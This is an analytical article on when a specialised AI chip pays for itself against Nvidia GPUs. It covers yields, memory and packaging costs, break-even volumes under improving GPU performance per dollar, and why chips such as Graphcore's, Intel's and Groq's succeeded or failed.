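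Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40 and 70 percent, most likely 60 percent, for the two dies in Nvidia's B200, each about 800 square millimetres. Under the simple formula, a 60 percent yield corresponds to 0.064 defects per square centimetre, lower than the 0.1 assumed in the example above. Each wafer would then give 38 good dies. At $27,000 a wafer, each good die would still cost about $700, because the better yield offsets the higher wafer price.

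The better yield would also cut each chip's share of the one-time costs in a 300-wafer run from $11,600 to about $8,700. But Nvidia has had far more wafers on which to find and fix problems than a 300-wafer customer will have, so it is reasonable to assume a 45 percent yield for a newcomer.

Small customers may also pay more per wafer. TSMC's price depends on volume and on the customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, although no public source gives the size of the discount. A higher wafer price matters little in a short run because the design costs far more than the wafers. At $20,000 per wafer, a 30 percent surcharge would add $1.8 million to an order of 300 wafers, less than 2 percent of a $100 million design budget, but $180 million to an order of 30,000.

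A start-up may find it harder to get 300 wafers made than to raise the $6 million to $9 million they cost. TechNode reports that TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. An order for 300 is about 0.2 percent of one month's output. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that TSMC now reportedly weighs customers' finances when it allocates capacity, and wants cash for any part of an order above a credit limit. A start-up with no sales would probably have a low limit.

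### How partly defective dies change the result

Chip companies rarely throw away a die with one defect, although the yield formula counts it as scrap. A GPU or AI accelerator consists largely of identical processing units, so the company can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip. Nvidia, for example, sells the A100 with 108 of the die's 128 processing units switched on.

Suppose identical units fill 80 percent of the 800 mm² die, and the designer accepts up to two faulty ones. The other 20 percent must have no defects. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the chance of that is 85 percent, and the chance of two defects or fewer among the identical units is 97 percent. Multiplying these gives a yield of 83 percent, or 53 usable dies per wafer instead of 29.

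The silicon cost then falls from $700 to about $380 per die. A 300-wafer run now yields 15,900 usable dies, so each die's share of the $100 million one-time cost falls from $11,600 to $6,300, a much larger drop in dollars.

A better yield saves this much only if someone wants the extra chips. A company that needs only 8,600 accelerators would order 163 wafers instead of 300 and save $2.7 million, but its one-time cost would stay at $11,600 per chip because it would still spread $100 million over 8,600 chips.

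Large sellers can also offer their best dies as a premium product and sell imperfect ones as cheaper models with fewer units. A company with one product usually has to switch off the same number of units on every chip, including the perfect ones, so that all its chips perform alike. In the example, if the die has 100 units, this reduces performance by 2 percent.

### Memory, packaging and boards

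The bare dies account for a small part of the cost of a finished AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the cost of a B200 to 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, $1,100 to packaging, about $1,000 to parts lost when packaging fails, and $900 to the two logic dies. That leaves roughly $500 for power delivery, the circuit board and final assembly. The total excludes research and development, so it covers only recurring costs.

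The 800 mm² accelerator can be treated as half a B200, with one die, 96 gigabytes of memory, and half the packaging and board costs. Epoch AI's central memory price of $15 per gigabyte makes the memory $1,440. Packaging yields are uncertain, and Epoch AI allows anything from 65 to 95 percent. At 80 percent, the recurring cost is:

($700 + $1,440) ÷ 0.8 + $550 + $250 ≈ $3,500

The division by 0.8 accounts for failed packages, which destroy the die and memory inside them. These failures also cut the number of finished chips in the 300-wafer run from 8,600 to about 6,900, so the same one-time costs are spread over fewer chips.

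| | 300 wafers | 30,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 6,900 | 690,000 |
| Recurring cost per chip | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Share of $100 million in one-time costs | $14,500 | $145 |
| **Total per chip** | **$18,000** | **$3,600** |
| Share of $500 million in one-time costs | $72,400 | $724 |
| **Total per chip** | **$75,900** | **$4,200** |

Inexperience probably costs a small buyer most in packaging. Each chip's share of $100 million would be about $12,200 at a packaging yield of 95 percent, but $17,800 at 65 percent. Epoch AI notes that packaging yields for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, were low early in production and improved later. A 300-wafer run may end before its yield improves.

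Bargaining power matters most for memory because it is the largest component cost. Suppliers negotiate memory prices with each customer, and Epoch AI says the price can vary considerably with volume and contract length. The components for all 6,900 chips would cost about $24 million. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent about $52 billion on AI chip components in 2025, more than 2,000 times as much.

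Boards are cheaper, but a small buyer probably pays more per board too, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of setting up its assembly line and test equipment over fewer boards. Putting the chip on a standard card that fits existing servers avoids some of that cost.

If the small buyer pays 50 percent more for every component, the recurring cost rises from $3,500 to $5,200, but the total rises by less than 10 percent, from $18,000 to $19,700. In the 30,000-wafer run, the same markup would raise the total by nearly half. Poor purchasing terms therefore hurt a large-volume challenger to Nvidia more than they hurt a company making a few thousand chips.

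Availability is a bigger worry for the small company. Packaging and memory were both bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and large buyers respond by committing money early. Nvidia's supply commitments recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Comparison with a GPU's price and production cost

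A B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000 and costs Nvidia $6,400 to produce. If the specialised accelerator does as much work as a B200 with half the silicon and half the memory, it costs its owner $18,000. That is about half the B200's selling price, but almost three times its production cost.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, so on average Nvidia spends about $25 to make products it sells for $100. At that rate, a $35,000 GPU would cost $8,800 to make. This is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the B200, partly because Nvidia's average includes complete servers and other equipment, which likely earn lower margins than the chips.

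Nvidia spends far more on development but spreads the cost over far more chips. Its operating expenses, which include chip design, software and sales, were $9.2 billion in that quarter, or 92 times the $100 million budget in the example. That was only 8 percent of revenue, or $2,800 on a $35,000 GPU, compared with $14,500 of development cost for each accelerator in the 300-wafer run.

The comparison depends heavily on the design budget. If the accelerator matches a B200, each chip from a 300-wafer run costs less than a $35,000 GPU as long as one-time costs stay below about $220 million. At $500 million, each chip costs $76,000, more than twice the GPU's price. To match Nvidia's production cost of $6,400 per GPU, the company would have to keep one-time costs to about $20 million, which is roughly the cost of a 3 nm mask set alone, excluding engineering.

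Performance matters just as much. If the specialised chip does no more work per square millimetre than the GPU, its owner needs two of them to replace one B200. Together they cost $36,000, which wipes out the savings even with the smaller budget. The design has to be clearly better than a GPU at its task, and the company has to find enough of that work to keep 6,900 chips busy. The longer the project takes, the better the design has to be, because GPUs keep improving.

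Finally, Nvidia can cut its prices. It could sell a $35,000 GPU for $18,000, matching the accelerator, and still keep a gross margin of about 51 percent. Even at $12,000, the sale would cover its share of operating expenses. The company that commissioned the accelerator can't lower its $18,000 cost per chip, because it has already spent the $100 million. If it sells the chips to others, it has to charge more than $18,000 to make a profit.

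Nvidia is unlikely to halve its prices for everyone because of one small rival. Replacing 6,900 GPUs at $35,000 each would cost Nvidia about $240 million in sales, or 0.2 percent of one quarter's data-centre revenue, and a general price cut would cost it far more. It could instead offer a discount to the one customer considering building a chip. Secwatch.observer also reports that Nvidia forecasts a lower gross margin for the following quarter, 71 to 72 percent, but that still leaves plenty of room for such a discount.

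A company planning a short run should therefore compare its expected cost per chip with the discounted GPU price it could negotiate, not the list price. If one-time costs are $100 million and the chip matches a B200, a 300-wafer run is still cheaper than buying B200s at a 40 percent discount, or $21,000 each, but more expensive than buying them at a 50 percent discount.

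## How large must the speed-up and the volume be for a special design to pay?

A company saves money by commissioning its own chip if the chip saves more than its one-time costs. A design that halves the cost of a workload repays $100 million of one-time costs once it replaces $200 million of spending on GPUs. If GPUs did not improve, a further speed-up would add little, and the size of the workload would matter most. But the computing power that a dollar buys has been growing by about 49 percent a year, so a special chip also needs a large enough initial lead to stay ahead of GPUs while the company is still buying it.

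### What a company saves on its own workload

Suppose a company would spend a total cost of ownership, TCO, to run a workload on GPUs. A special chip does S times as much work per dollar, counting every cost except the one-time costs. The workload then costs TCO ÷ S, so the company saves:

saving = TCO × (1 − 1/S)

Researchers who study data centres built from custom chips have proposed a "two-for-two rule". A custom chip is likely to save money if running the workload for a year costs at least twice the chip's one-time costs and the chip at least doubles the work done per dollar. At exactly those values, the first year's saving is 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1 times the one-time costs, so the company breaks even after one year.

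| Gain in work per dollar (S) | Share of the GPU bill saved | GPU bill needed to repay $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | $1.1 billion |
| 1.5 | 33% | $300 million |
| 2 | 50% | $200 million |
| 4 | 75% | $133 million |
| 10 | 90% | $111 million |
| 100 | 99% | $101 million |

A special design loses money at any speed-up if its one-time costs exceed the whole GPU bill, because a company can't save more than it would have spent. This is the usual problem with a short production run. In the 300-wafer example, the GPU bill was about $240 million and the gain before one-time costs was tenfold, so the savings could cover at most about $217 million in one-time costs.

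The bill must also be money the company has not yet spent. If it already owns the GPUs, replacing them saves only their electricity and upkeep, and brings in whatever they sell for. A custom chip therefore makes most sense when the workload is growing or the GPUs are due for replacement anyway.

The researchers who proposed the two-for-two rule later advised aiming for an eightfold gain. On a $1 billion bill, the first doubling saves $500 million, the second $250 million and the third $125 million. They treat the second doubling mainly as insurance in case the chip falls short of expectations or programmers find ways to run the workload faster on the old hardware. The third allows for improvements in GPUs before the chip is ready.

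### How many GPUs the new chip must replace

Google researchers applied the same arithmetic to AI chips. Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2022), in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, describe software that takes one or more neural networks and searches for a chip design to run them. To judge whether such chips would be worth making, they calculate a return on investment:

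return = TCO × (S − 1) ÷ (one-time costs × S)

Since (S − 1) ÷ S equals 1 − 1/S, the return is the saving divided by the one-time costs, and a return of 1 is break-even. The one-time costs are engineers' pay, masks and licences for circuit blocks. The researchers estimated the engineering effort by averaging the time spent on a small research chip, 12.5 engineer-years, and on Tesla's self-driving chip, 117 engineer-years. That gives about 65 engineer-years at $396,000 each, or about $26 million.

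Their baseline is a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, priced at $199,000 and used for three years. For chips designed around a single neural network, with gains of 1.84 to 3.91 times per dollar, they find that the company breaks even at 2,164 to 3,534 accelerators. These figures are the number of GPUs replaced, so the company may need fewer new chips.

These thresholds are low because the one-time costs are low. If each A100 and its share of the server draw about 800 watts, owning one for three years costs about $27,000. The published thresholds then imply one-time costs of about $44 million. If the one-time costs were $100 million, the thresholds would rise to about 4,900 to 8,100 GPUs, and at $500 million they would be about 25,000 to 40,000.

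The gains are also uncertain. They are simulated gains in performance per watt, which the researchers use as a stand-in for performance per dollar. The baseline is Google's TPU v3, but TPU costs are confidential, so the researchers used the A100's price instead. Google presumably pays less than that for a TPU, so it would save less by replacing one and would need a larger volume to break even.

But the formula leaves out some benefits. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a half-second delay in Bing's search results cut revenue per user by 1.2 percent, so a faster chip can earn money as well as save it. They also show how much volume matters, since replacing 8,000 accelerators with chips that are 1.5 times better per dollar gives a higher return than replacing 2,000 with chips that are 100 times better.

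### The estimate for ChatGPT

*Chiplet Cloud* applies this reasoning to a single large workload. It compares one-time costs of $35 million with a cost of $255 million a year to run ChatGPT on GPUs, which matches a 2023 press estimate of $700,000 a day. It concludes that a 1.14-fold gain per dollar would be enough to justify the chip.

The saving formula gives a break-even speed-up of 1.16, slightly higher than the paper's 1.14. To recover $35 million in one-time costs within a year, the company must cut its $255 million GPU bill to $220 million or less, and 255 ÷ 220 is 1.16. The paper does not show its working, but its figure probably comes from dividing the one-time costs by the GPU bill and adding one (1 + 35/255 = 1.14). That would be correct if $255 million were the bill on the new chips. With a 1.14-fold gain, the workload would cost $224 million on the new chips, or $259 million with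 the one-time costs, about $4 million more than staying with GPUs.

The error is harmless here but grows as the workload shrinks. When the workload's cost is twice the one-time costs, the shortcut gives a required gain of 1.5 instead of 2. When the two are equal, it gives 2, although no gain would be enough.

The inputs affect the result more than this error does. If one-time costs were $100 million, the chip would need a 1.65-fold gain to pay for itself in a year. If they were $500 million, no gain would be large enough for it to pay for itself in a year, and it would need a 2.9-fold gain to do so over three years.

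A three-year calculation also assumes that the bill stays the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year because of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. If ChatGPT's users had wanted the same amount of work at the same quality, a $255 million bill might have fallen to between $25 million and $51 million a year later. At $25 million, even a $35 million design could not pay for itself that year.

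Demand has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* estimates that a $500 million chip design would pay for itself in 24 days at OpenAI's current spending on running models, which implies savings of about $21 million a day. The estimate is rough, and the 24 days would begin only once the chips were installed and running the workload. Even if the actual savings were many times smaller, the design would still pay for itself within a year or two.

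### A model in which general-purpose chips keep improving

The saving formula compares two chips at one moment, but *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) models a buyer's choice over time. The buyer can purchase one special chip and keep it, or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The special chip is the better choice if it does more total work over the period.

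In their model the general-purpose chip is a CPU, and a GPU counts as specialised. The speed-up is the special chip's performance divided by that of the first general-purpose chip, so it is measured per chip and not per dollar. If general-purpose chips improve by a fraction λ each year, and the money lasts T years, the special chip breaks even when (their equation 5):

speed-up = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + λ))

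The right-hand side is the average performance of the general-purpose chips over the T years, with the first one set to 1.

T depends on how much more the special chip costs. If a general-purpose chip lasts m years and the special chip costs three times as much, the same money buys general-purpose chips for 3m years. Each chip costs κ to produce. The special chip also carries its share of the total one-time costs F, spread over N chips. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a general-purpose chip carries fixed costs equal to its production cost, as Intel's accounts suggested, so it costs 2κ in all. They also assume that both sellers add the same percentage markup, which then cancels out. This gives their equation 6:

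T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (κ × N))

They set F at $30 million, κ at $50 and m at four years. The $50 is Intel's total production cost in 2015, about $20 billion, divided by the roughly 400 million processors it sold. The $30 million is for an older process node. They estimate $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018, which would raise every threshold by a factor of 2.7.

If a million special chips are made, each costs $80, including a $30 share of the one-time costs, against $100 for a general-purpose chip. T is therefore 4 × 80/100, or 3.2 years. At 48 percent improvement a year, the total improvement over that time is a factor of 1.48 to the power 3.2, or about 3.51. The natural logarithm of 1.48 is 0.392, so the break-even speed-up is (3.51 − 1) ÷ (3.2 × 0.392), or 2.0. This matches the published threshold of about a million chips for a twofold speed-up.

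The 48 percent rate is the official estimate of how fast CPUs improved per dollar from 2000 to 2004. The rate had dropped to 8 percent for the period from 2008 to 2013. The last column of the table follows from equation 6.

| Annual improvement of general-purpose chips | Speed-up | Special chips needed | Years of use implied (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 100 | 83,000 | 16 |
| 48% | 10 | 167,000 | 9 |
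| 48% | 2 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 8% | 100 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 8% | 10 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 8% | 2 | 81,000 | 17 |

The thresholds at 8 percent are poor guides to a real project, because nobody will run a chip for 82 years, or even 17. They do show that slower progress in general-purpose chips gives a special chip more time to earn back its cost.

The model can also underestimate special chips. It assumes that buyers of general-purpose chips get every improvement immediately but pay for a new chip only every four years. Thompson and Spanuth defend this assumption by arguing that large users are always replacing part of their stock. But a buyer who kept each chip for four years would miss the improvements made between purchases. If performance rises only at each replacement, the threshold for a twofold speed-up when general-purpose chips improve by 48 percent a year drops from a million chips to about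 350,000.

Rewriting software for a special chip raises the thresholds further. At an estimated $11 per line of code, rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million to the fixed costs. Rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would add about $500 million and multiply the thresholds by almost 18. These costs also discourage companies that have moved to a special chip from switching back.

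### The model with today's AI chips

The number of chips needed for a special design to pay depends on one-time costs divided by the production cost per chip. A modern AI accelerator costs far more to make than a $50 processor, which lowers that number. Thompson and Spanuth's inputs give a ratio of 600,000. With one-time costs of $100 million and Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 to produce a B200, the ratio is about 15,600. With one-time costs of $500 million, it is about 78,000.

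The rate of improvement is back at the level of the early 2000s. Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, this performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). The data cover 24 chips, including TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Comparing only Nvidia's main chips in the first and last quarters gives about 46 percent a year, so the result does not depend on the special chips.

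An older Epoch AI study of GPUs found slower progress. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for all GPUs (about 33 percent a year) and every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning (about 40 percent a year).

At 49 percent, with the same four-year replacement cycle and the original price assumptions, a twofold speed-up needs about 27,000 chips to repay $100 million. This case is the first row of the next table, and the other rows change what the buyer pays for each kind of chip.

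| Pricing assumption | Twofold speed-up, $100 million | Twofold speed-up, $500 million | Fourfold speed-up, $100 million | Fourfold speed-up, $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal markups, with a GPU's fixed costs equal to its production cost | 27,000 | 136,000 | 8,100 | 40,000 |
| Equal markups, with $2,800 of fixed costs per GPU | 118,000 | 591,000 | 14,000 | 71,000 |
| GPU bought at $35,000, special chip obtained at cost | 4,700 | 24,000 | 2,200 | 11,000 |

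The second row uses Nvidia's cost structure instead of Intel's, with operating expenses of about $2,800 per GPU. If both sellers charged the same markup, a design with a twofold speed-up would need more than four times as many chips to break even as in the first row.

The third row drops the assumption of equal markups, which lowers the threshold by a factor of 25. That assumption doesn't fit a company that makes AI chips for its own use and so avoids paying Nvidia's profit, though it may have been reasonable for a general model. SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's gross margin on the H100 above 85 percent. A start-up that sells its chips falls between the second and third rows, since it needs some profit but may accept much less than Nvidia does.

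So a custom AI chip pays off today mostly because the buyer avoids Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia cut its price to $21,000 for this buyer, the threshold would rise from 4,700 chips to about 9,900. The model also assumes that every chip ends up with no resale value. If the GPU instead kept 20 percent of its price after four years and the special chip kept nothing, the threshold would be about 6,400.

The rate of improvement has a smaller effect. The same threshold ranges from about 3,400 to 6,500 chips across Epoch AI's confidence interval for that rate, and from 3,100 to 3,800 with the older GPU rates.

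These thresholds are close to the number of chips a short run can supply. A B200-sized chip has two large dies, so 300 wafers would yield only about 3,400 chips. That is too few for a twofold speed-up to pay off, even with a $100 million budget and no discount from Nvidia. A fourfold speed-up would pay off with a budget of $100 million, but not $500 million.

### How long a design stays ahead

Large companies buy chips every quarter, so a design has to stay competitive after its launch. If the work GPUs do per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, a special chip that starts with twice as much is only 1.34 times better after one year. GPUs catch up after 1.7 years, and the company should then stop ordering the special chip.

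If the company buys at a steady rate over those 1.7 years, it saves half of the GPU bill at first and nothing at the end, for an average of 28 percent. The total saving equals about half of one year's GPU purchases. To repay $100 million, the company would have to spend about $207 million a year on GPUs for this workload. This is close to the two-for-two rule, though here the saving is spread over 1.7 years of purchases.

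A fourfold lead lasts 3.5 years and saves about 1.6 times a year's purchases, so the company needs to spend only about $63 million a year for the design to pay. Speed-up matters a good deal more than it appears to in the first table. In the simple saving formula, going from a twofold to a fourfold gain cuts the required spending by a third. When the calculation includes GPU improvement, the cut is more than two-thirds, because a larger lead saves more on each purchase and lasts longer.

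GPUs also improve while a specialised chip is being designed. A chip planned to deliver twice the performance per dollar of today's GPUs would be about 10 percent worse than the GPUs on sale two years later. To launch with a twofold lead, its designers would have to aim for 4.4 times today's performance per dollar. Part of that gain comes from newer memory and a newer process node, which Nvidia can also use, but the rest has to come from the design.

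Timing is partly luck, because progress has been uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A special chip released in early 2023 had more than a year before it faced much better GPUs, while one released in mid-2024 faced them soon after.

### Whether specialisation is becoming more attractive

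Thompson and Spanuth argued that as CPUs improved more slowly, users would move to specialised chips, which would leave less money to improve CPUs and so push still more users away. This looks like evidence against the view that mass-market chips usually win.

Much of the conflict disappears if GPUs are counted as mass-market chips. The shift that Thompson and Spanuth describe was largely from CPUs to GPUs, but a new AI accelerator has to beat the GPU. GPUs have lately improved about as fast as CPUs did in the period when, by Thompson and Spanuth's model, a special design with a twofold speed-up needed a volume of a million chips to pay for itself. The slowdown that made special chips attractive in 2018 has not happened in the market where AI accelerators compete.

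Their evidence for the slowdown is also less certain than the 8 percent figure suggests. They acknowledge that economists debate the official price data, and a standard speed test shows CPU performance still rising by 22 percent a year after 2005. The test does not account for price, but if 22 percent were the right rate, a special design with a twofold speed-up would need a volume of about 278,000 chips to be worthwhile, instead of 81,000.

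The argument for specialisation is much stronger at high volume. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about $10 billion of spending on Google's TPU v6e by the end of 2025. On paper, each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. That overstates the real advantage, since the TPU figure is again a procurement cost and the speeds are peak ratings. But at this volume, the advantage doesn't need to be large for a special design to pay. If the same work would have cost 5 percent more on GPUs, the TPUs would have saved $500 million.

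Thompson and Spanuth similarly expect demand for about a thousand processors to be too little to finance a special chip. Their example is climate modellers, who could benefit from one but are too small a group to pay for it. Cloud companies can sometimes solve this by building a chip and renting it to many small customers, but only if those customers need the same calculations for long enough for the company to recover the design cost.

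## Why have some specialised AI chips succeeded and others failed?

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium have succeeded because their owners could fill whole data centres with them and kept designing better versions. Most other specialised AI chips have struggled, but their low volume was often a result of their problems rather than the cause.

The break-even formulas assume that a chip arrives on time, runs the customer's software and suits their AI models, and that the foundry can make enough units. In practice, GPUs improve during the design period, programmers have to rewrite and maintain software, researchers change their models, and suppliers serve their largest customers first.

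### GPUs improve before the special chip arrives

Graphcore, a British start-up founded in 2016, sold an AI accelerator called an intelligence processing unit. XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* describes a design with more than 1,000 small processor cores and built-in instructions for common neural-network operations. The last version, launched in March 2022, had a peak rate of 350 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That was 12 percent more than Nvidia's A100, which Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* lists at 312 trillion. Later that month, Nvidia announced the H100, with a peak rate of about 990 trillion. Peak rates are an imperfect guide to useful work, but a nearly threefold gap is hard to make up through clever design.

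Intel lost a similar race with chips from Nervana, a start-up it bought in 2016. It planned to give customers Nervana's first training chip in 2017 but didn't launch a commercial version until November 2019. By then Nvidia had built units for matrix multiplication, which it calls tensor cores, into its V100 GPU, so the GPU already had much of the specialised chip's appeal. Intel paid about $2 billion for a competing start-up, Habana Labs, in December 2019 and stopped work on Nervana's training chip early in 2020. Volume doesn't explain this failure, because Intel had the money and sales force for a large production run and dropped Nervana for another specialised chip.

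Nvidia now releases a new GPU generation every year. Vera Rubin is the 2026 generation, Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027, and Feynman is due in 2028. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. After Nvidia launches a better GPU, competitors therefore have less time to sell their chips before that GPU is widely used.

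Even a good specialised chip may not lead for long. In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis added Amazon's Trainium3 to InferenceX, its benchmark for running trained models (inference). The chip delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). But on 1 December, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering Nvidia Vera Rubin servers with 2.5 times the inference performance of its GB300 servers, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026).

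Amazon gave no price comparison, so the gain per dollar may be much smaller. In Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call (Nvidia, 2026), Jensen Huang, then chief executive, put the company's revenue from a one-gigawatt data centre at about $25 billion for the GB300's generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Nvidia thus keeps part of the gain from each improvement, and Trainium3 may remain cheaper for some work. Its successor, Trainium4, should have ten times the 4-bit computing speed and five times the memory bandwidth. Amazon expects to have it in production in the second half of 2027, about two years after announcing it.

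### Customers need software and support

Graphcore raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion at its peak. According to Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*, it had $2.7 million in revenue and a $204 million pre-tax loss in 2022. A Graphcore machine with four chips cost about $32,000 at its 2020 launch. If all of the 2022 revenue came from hardware at that price, the company sold about 340 chips that year.

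Sales of 340 chips can't cover the cost of an advanced design, but that doesn't explain why customers stayed away. HyperAI, a Dutch cloud company, chose Graphcore in 2021 because its chief executive thought the chips could beat Nvidia's. According to Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*, HyperAI could not get technical support and became an Nvidia partner instead. Graphcore had laid off many of the people who could have provided that support. It also lost a deal with Microsoft, and American export controls forced it out of China in 2023.

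Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, blamed a lack of investment. Harold, in *SoftBank buys Graphcore*, blames poor execution and a product that did not fit the market. Both explanations are plausible, as weak sales discouraged investors and the lack of money then made support worse. SoftBank bought the company in July 2024. Reports put the price between $400 million and $600 million, and sources told Sifted that it was less than investors had put in (*Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation*, 2024). Graphcore kept its name and planned to hire more staff in Britain.

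Intel had far more money but struggled with Gaudi, the line of accelerators it acquired with Habana. It aimed for $500 million of Gaudi sales in 2024. At the list price of $125,000 for eight of the newest chips, that meant about 32,000 chips, enough to bring even a $500 million design budget down to about $16,000 per chip. In October 2024 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that the company would miss the target. He blamed the difficulty of using the software and the change from one Gaudi generation to the next. Intel then decided to use the planned successor, Falcon Shores, only for internal testing.

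Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, its programming system for GPUs. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that several hundred million GPUs can run CUDA programs. Developers want their work to run on as many machines as possible, so they usually write for CUDA first. They also trust it more, because when a program fails on a new chip, they can't easily tell whether the fault is in their own code or the chipmaker's.

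Huang added that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of an AI company's software by tuning it. If that is typical, a specialised chip that looks twice as fast as a GPU may lose its lead once someone tunes the GPU's software. Tuning can speed up the specialised chip too, but its maker has to employ the people to do it.

Large buyers can afford to hire people who write low-level programs for chips. Patel pointed out that five cloud companies provide about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and can write such programs themselves. OpenAI, for example, uses its own programming language, Triton, which can produce code for chips from companies other than Nvidia. Creative Strategies' *Nvidia Management on GPU vs. Custom ASIC Debate* argues that CUDA's wide use will matter less if the largest cloud companies come to rely on their own chips.

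Software costs add to the advantage of high volume. A team of 200 engineers, at an assumed $300,000 each, costs $60 million a year. That is $8,700 a year for each of the 6,900 accelerators from a 300-wafer run, but $43 for each of the roughly 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI estimates Amazon has made.

### AI models keep changing

Etched, an American start-up, announced a chip called Sohu in June 2024, along with $120 million of funding, and reportedly raised about $500 million more in January 2026. Sohu runs only transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. Etched's risk is that researchers will abandon the transformer, which they have not done so far. Taalas takes a greater risk by building a single model into each chip.

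Researchers keep modifying the transformer. Huang listed new attention mechanisms, hybrids that replace some attention layers with state-space layers (which compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary), and models that combine next-word prediction with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. He argued that better manufacturing improves chips by only about 25 percent a year, so larger gains have to come from new algorithms, which are easier to try on a programmable chip.

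Patel objected that AI consists mostly of predictable matrix multiplications, which do not need a GPU's scheduling circuits. He noted that TPUs had trained Claude and Gemini, which he counted among the three best models. This is strong evidence that a specialised chip can be flexible enough for leading AI research, but it is not much help in judging a chip as narrowly specialised as Sohu.

Google's TPU line survived a change in the kinds of neural network it ran. Google began using the first TPU for inference in 2015, and its engineers reported in 2017 that multilayer perceptrons and LSTMs made up about 90 percent of the chip's work. Google researchers introduced the transformer the same year, and it later displaced LSTMs in language processing. The TPU line survived because the transformer also relies on matrix multiplication and because Google kept releasing new versions. The second generation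 added the floating-point arithmetic needed for training, which a start-up with money for only one design could not have done.

A company that develops its own models can also choose operations that run well on hardware. Amazon's language model Ergo, released in December 2026, uses a simple function called squared ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and squares the rest. Xie and colleagues explain that programmers can merge this step with neighbouring ones and skip work on the zeros, and that the function needs fewer weights than the usual choice. A start-up that sells chips to other companies can't choose which operations its customers' models use.

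### Large customers get scarce parts first

Huang told Patel that memory makers and other suppliers build factories for Nvidia because they know Nvidia can sell what they make. A company without large, steady sales cannot give suppliers that assurance. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips would take 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, leaving less capacity for companies that had not reserved it.

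Nvidia is short of parts as well. In August 2026 Huang said that demand was growing much faster than supply. Nvidia forecast 70 percent sales growth for its next financial year that month, and raised the forecast to about 75 percent in November. Custom-chip programmes have the same problem. Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the memory shortage could delay the use of chips Broadcom had already shipped, according to CRN.

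Some designers avoid high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Groq, a start-up founded in 2016 by a former TPU engineer, stored models in SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor. It did this mainly for speed, but SRAM takes up a lot of space. Groq's first chip held about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each needed about 300 chips just to store it. Groq therefore had to buy many more logic dies, made on an old 14 nm process.

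Groq raised $750 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $6.9 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed its technology for a reported $20 billion and hired its founder, while Groq continued as a separate company. Groq's investors did very well, but Nvidia now sells a chip called Groq 3 to supplement its GPU systems, not to replace them. Huang said that the chip serves customers who will pay more for very fast answers, and that it has lower throughput and a higher cost per token, the unit of text a language model produces. He expected the vast majority of data centres to use only Vera Rubin.

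Amazon has since announced an SRAM-based version of Trainium for similar work, so large companies can now supply this niche themselves.

Cerebras, another American start-up, makes each chip from an entire wafer, so 300 wafers yield at most 300 chips. The 2024 version has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Spreading a $100 million design cost over 300 chips would add $333,000 to the cost of each, but a system built around one reportedly sells for $2 million or more. Sales of a few hundred chips can therefore cover the cost of a design if the price of each is high enough.

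Cerebras still needed big customers. In 2023, 83 percent of its $78.7 million in revenue came from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras.

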